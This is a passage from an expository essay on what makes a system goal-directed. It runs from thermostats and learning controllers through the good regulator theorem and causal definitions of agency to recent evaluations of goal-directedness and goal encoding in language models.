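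The forecast controller in the earlier example starts the heater at four if the forecast implies that the office will cool to 12 degrees. The best way to run the warning test is to send the controller a false forecast. Suppose the forecast implies 10 degrees but the office cools only to 12. The controller still starts the heater at three, and the office is warm by seven, an hour too soon. This mistake is good evidence that the controller acts on a sign of what is coming, because nothing in the office itself was a reason to start before four. The test guards against mistaking a prompt correction for foresight, as Warren seems to have done.

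Animals often use both feedback and anticipation. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) described what happens when ice-cold air blows past a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates heat when the blood cools, but it acts only as a reserve. The brain's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already signalled the cold. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can't act until some error has occurred, whereas regulation by the cause of a disturbance could in principle be perfect. It is perfect only if the signal is accurate, however, so the forecast controller also needs a thermostat as a reserve.

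The thermostat fails the rewiring test because, if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it leaves the cooler on all night. The forecast controller also fails, and the colder the forecast, the earlier it starts to cool the office.

The planning controller has a model of the building, a rule that predicts the temperature from the weather and the heater. It tries out starting times in the model and picks the latest one that gives 20 degrees by eight. The 2026 survey *Agentic World Modeling* describes AI agents as using models in much the same way, to anticipate the consequences of possible actions. When the forecast implies 12 degrees, the planning controller starts the heater at four, so on an ordinary night nobody could tell it from the forecast controller.

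The planner and the forecast controller behave differently when somebody fits a heater that is twice as strong and corrects the planner's model to match. The planner now starts at six, while the forecast controller still starts at four and has the office warm two hours early. The planner's action depends on the result it predicts, which brings it closer to Perry's idea of acting for the sake of a result. But if nobody corrects the model, the planner also starts at four, and if somebody installs a cooler instead, the planner switches it on and predicts a warm office. When a planner works well, we can explain its actions by its predictions, but the rewiring test shows that it may not detect when those predictions stop coming true.

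A learning controller could be much simpler. Suppose one has two switches and keeps a score for each, its estimate of how many degrees the office gains in an hour with that switch on. After every hour it moves the score of the switch it used halfway towards the change it just measured. When the office is cold it uses the switch with the higher score, except that every fourth hour it uses the other one. For months the left switch has worked the heater and the right switch a cooler, but then an electrician swaps the wires.

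| Hour | Score of left switch | Score of right switch | Switch used | Change in office (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | Left | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | Left | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | Left | −2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −2 | Right, as a trial | +2 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0 | Right | +2 |

Without the trial in the fourth hour, the left switch's score would sink towards −2 but never below it, and the controller would cool the office for ever. "Let it learn" therefore has to include letting it try something else.

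Passing the rewiring test justifies the stronger claim that the controller uses the right switch because doing so has warmed the office. The test guards against reading a purpose into a fixed response that happens to suit its surroundings. It still leaves some doubt about what the controller's goal is. If somebody holds a warm lamp to the thermometer and the controller stops heating a cold office, it has learned to control the thermometer reading rather than the temperature of the office.

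| Controller | Corrects a disturbance? | Prepares after a warning? | Changes its actions after rewiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Forecast controller with a thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner with a fixed model | Yes, if it plans again after each reading | Yes | Only if somebody corrects the model |
| Learner with two switches | Yes | No | Yes, while it can still learn |

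The learner passes the rewiring test but fails the warning test because it cannot read a forecast, and the forecast controller does the reverse. The tests therefore do not rank systems on a single scale from thermostats to people. A machine that plans far ahead may be poor at detecting that its actions have stopped working.

### Does every good regulator contain a model?

The planner has a model because somebody gave it one. Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which is often quoted as a slogan. If the title were literally true, anything that did well enough at the disturbance test would contain a model.

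In their set-up, the system produces an event S, the regulator produces a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. In the office, S could be a cold or a mild night, R high or low heating, and Z the temperature in the morning. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy, a measure of how much the outcome varies:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. Suppose that half the nights are cold, and that high heating on a cold night and low heating on a mild night both give 20 degrees, while low heating on a cold night gives 15. A regulator that always matches the heating to the night gives 20 degrees every morning, and H(Z) is 0. If it tosses a coin on cold nights, a quarter of the mornings are at 15 degrees, and H(Z) is about 0.81.

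The proof starts by supposing that a best regulator sometimes answers the same kind of night in two ways with different outcomes. Making one of those answers a little more common, and the other a little rarer, would make the outcomes more unequal in frequency and so lower the entropy. But then the regulator was not the best after all. So whatever responses a best regulator makes to one kind of night, they all have the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without losing anything. This leaves a rule with exactly one response for each state of the system, which mathematicians write as a mapping

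h: S → R

The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows such a rule. Conant and Ashby counted the rule as a model because the regulator's actions are then the system's own events "as seen through a mapping".

Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators might do just as well without being models, though they would be needlessly complicated. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the title of Conant and Ashby's paper therefore overstates the theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the more damaging objection that the mapping may give the same response to every state. For example, if an office is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees by itself, the best regulator never switches anything on, whether the night is cold or mild. By Conant and Ashby's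 definition, this regulator is still a model of the weather.

Their measure of success also does not depend on which outcome the regulator produces. A broken heating system that leaves the office at exactly 5 degrees every morning has an entropy of 0, so it counts as perfect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are unlikely to hold in real settings.

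The slogan may survive because "model" can mean so little. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts the slogan and grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature, but points out that nobody concludes the thermostat is therefore conscious. The same caution applies to foresight, since a rule that turns the heater on when the room is cold contains no prediction.

Control theory has a stricter result of this kind, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the mid-1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it in a comparison with Conant and Ashby's theorem, a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. Watt's governor contains no such copy, which is consistent with its wheel settling at 96 instead of 100.

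Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem that covers every regulator but requires an observer. The observer first chooses a "good set" of states in which the machine and its surroundings ought to stay, such as those where a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The machine is a good regulator if there are some starting conditions from which it and its surroundings never leave that set. The observer can then consistently treat the machine's inner states as beliefs about its surroundings, possibly trivial ones, which it updates using its sensor readings.

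On this account the goal comes from the observer too. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees also keeps it between 15 and 25, and stops the pipes from freezing. All three are good sets, and passing the disturbance test once does not distinguish between them. We can narrow the choice by chilling the room slowly. If the heater comes on at 19 degrees, "stop the pipes from freezing" describes an effect of the thermostat but poorly predicts when it will act. Virgo and colleagues accept that the patterns behind a good interpretation are real, so the observer cannot choose just any goal.

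### A mouse on the ice

The rewiring test closely resembles what Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) presented in *Discovering Agents* as the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

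Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, and it has a 75 per cent chance of going the way it chose and a 25 per cent chance of slipping the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that somebody changes the ice so that the mouse goes the way it chose only 25 per cent of the time. The two chances change places, and the mouse should choose left in order to end up on the right. If it would do so once it had found out about the ice, its choice depends on what choosing brings about.

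Kenton and colleagues also discuss a heater altered so that it cools. The thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it does not change after training.

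Perry had asked for something similar in 1917, when he required the result to be the independent variable. Kenton and colleagues discuss earlier accounts by Daniel Dennett, Wiener, Ashby and others, but not Perry's, and the similarity is not evidence that he influenced them. Perry wanted the individual animal to learn by trial, whereas the 2022 definition accepts any route by which the change could reach the policy, including telling a person about it. A migrating bird might not meet that definition by itself but might meet it in combination with natural selection.

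Including the creation process makes the definition broad. A roof and its builder together would meet it, because the builder would have used something else if tiles let in the rain. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. This breadth seems harmless as long as people say which system they mean, but it would be a mistake to credit a finished machine with the flexibility of the process that produced it.

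A finished machine can still pass if it has a memory. Suppose a thermometer reads the same in two offices, but the left switch works the heater in one and the right switch in the other. A controller with a fixed program could try a switch, record what happened and act on the record. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, and an agent does nearly as well as possible in both without being told which one it is in, then its memory at that point must differ between the two. "Let it learn" can therefore mean letting the machine fill its memory without changing its program.

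### What a capable agent has to know

The learner's two scores amount to a very small model, because they predict what each switch will do in an hour. Richens and colleagues conclude that more capable agents must have larger models, when those agents can achieve many different goals, some of them several steps away.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. The agent can get from any state to any other, the rules never change, and at least two actions are always available. The agent receives goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one" or "do either this or that". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

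In the proof, we ask the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a heater lights on 70 per cent of attempts, which the agent knows and we don't. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways over the next ten attempts, by having the heater light at most r times or more than r times. Its first action must show which alternative it is pursuing. The chance of at most 6 successes is about 35 per cent, and the chance of at most 7 is about 62 per cent. As we raise r, a good agent therefore pursues "more than r" until r reaches 7, then switches to "at most r", so we can infer that the heater lights about seven times in ten. By repeating this for every action in every state, we can reconstruct the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

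If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is our estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the heater, with P at 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value for goals up to depth 101, and within about 0.007 for goals up to depth 10,001. The further ahead the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurately its behaviour must reflect the results of its actions.

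Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal that is judged immediately after its first action, even though its behaviour reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. If lighting the heater is the most likely way to warm the room in the next minute, the agent should do it whether it works 70 per cent of the time or 90. It needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. An ordinary thermostat has one fixed goal and responds only to the present temperature, so this theorem gives no reason to look for a model in it.

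In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. Their method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment. The extended theorem also requires success at far fewer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) works out the limits for an agent that is competent only in some areas. Where the agent is not competent, its behaviour fits more than one model, and nobody can tell from the behaviour which model is right.

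Richens and colleagues say that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, but that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't identify the agent's goals, because it takes them as given. They compare their result with two older procedures. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a model, and their own method finds the model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure needs two of the three to find the third, and someone who has only watched a machine behave has only the policy.

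### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Language models give evaluators a practical version of this problem, since a model that builds a poor tower of blocks may lack the ability to do better or may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

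(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To estimate the model's ability, they separately had it estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size when choosing blocks. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 18 and the model's actual ones 17. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulation predicts.

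They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

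Some of these tasks include a disturbance test. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones. In another, a tower of 15 blocks kept falling down, and the model had to choose whether to rebuild it. None of the tasks changes what an action brings about, so the scores are evidence of persistence more than of acting for the sake of a result in Perry's sense. Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, and a model fully committed to that goal would appear to put little effort into measuring blocks. The companies have since replaced these models, so the method matters more than the rankings.

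*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rewiring test. The study had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change the model's performance. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key every time. This behaviour alone does not show whether the model picked up the key only as a means of opening the door.

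Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model could see that there was no door, without having to learn this by trial, and it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It had therefore mostly been treating the key as a means. But 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The figure would presumably have been about half if the key had no effect on the model's choice. An observer could be wrong in either direction about the model's goal, since someone who saw only the useless keys might conclude that the model was collecting them.

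Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough, and that researchers should also look inside the model. From their model's internal activity, they could recover a rough map of its position and the goal's. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for the goals themselves in a model that writes computer code. They gave it lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking words for palindromes. They found a signal for the next job in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. They could usually put this signal into words shortly before the model began writing code for that job. When they copied the signal from a Python run into a C++ run, the model did the same job in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases.

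This is evidence of a state that comes before the act and allows for different means, which is more than anyone has found in a governor. But the model could still do the job with those 122 heads blocked, and its performance fell sharply only when Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 250. They propose that the model keeps going back to the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works on whatever is missing, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. If they are right, it works rather like the feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what happens next. But Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle, so a model can contain a goal that researchers can read and still do badly at the disturbance test.

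Scoring schemes for AI systems have begun to score such properties separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes FIT-Eval, which has one score for purpose (a stable goal that structures behaviour) and another for foresight (predicting consequences and using the predictions in decisions). Warren's definition would have merged the two. The lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". A thermostat is hard to place on this scale, because it is purely reactive but the 20 degrees marked on its dial seems to represent a goal.
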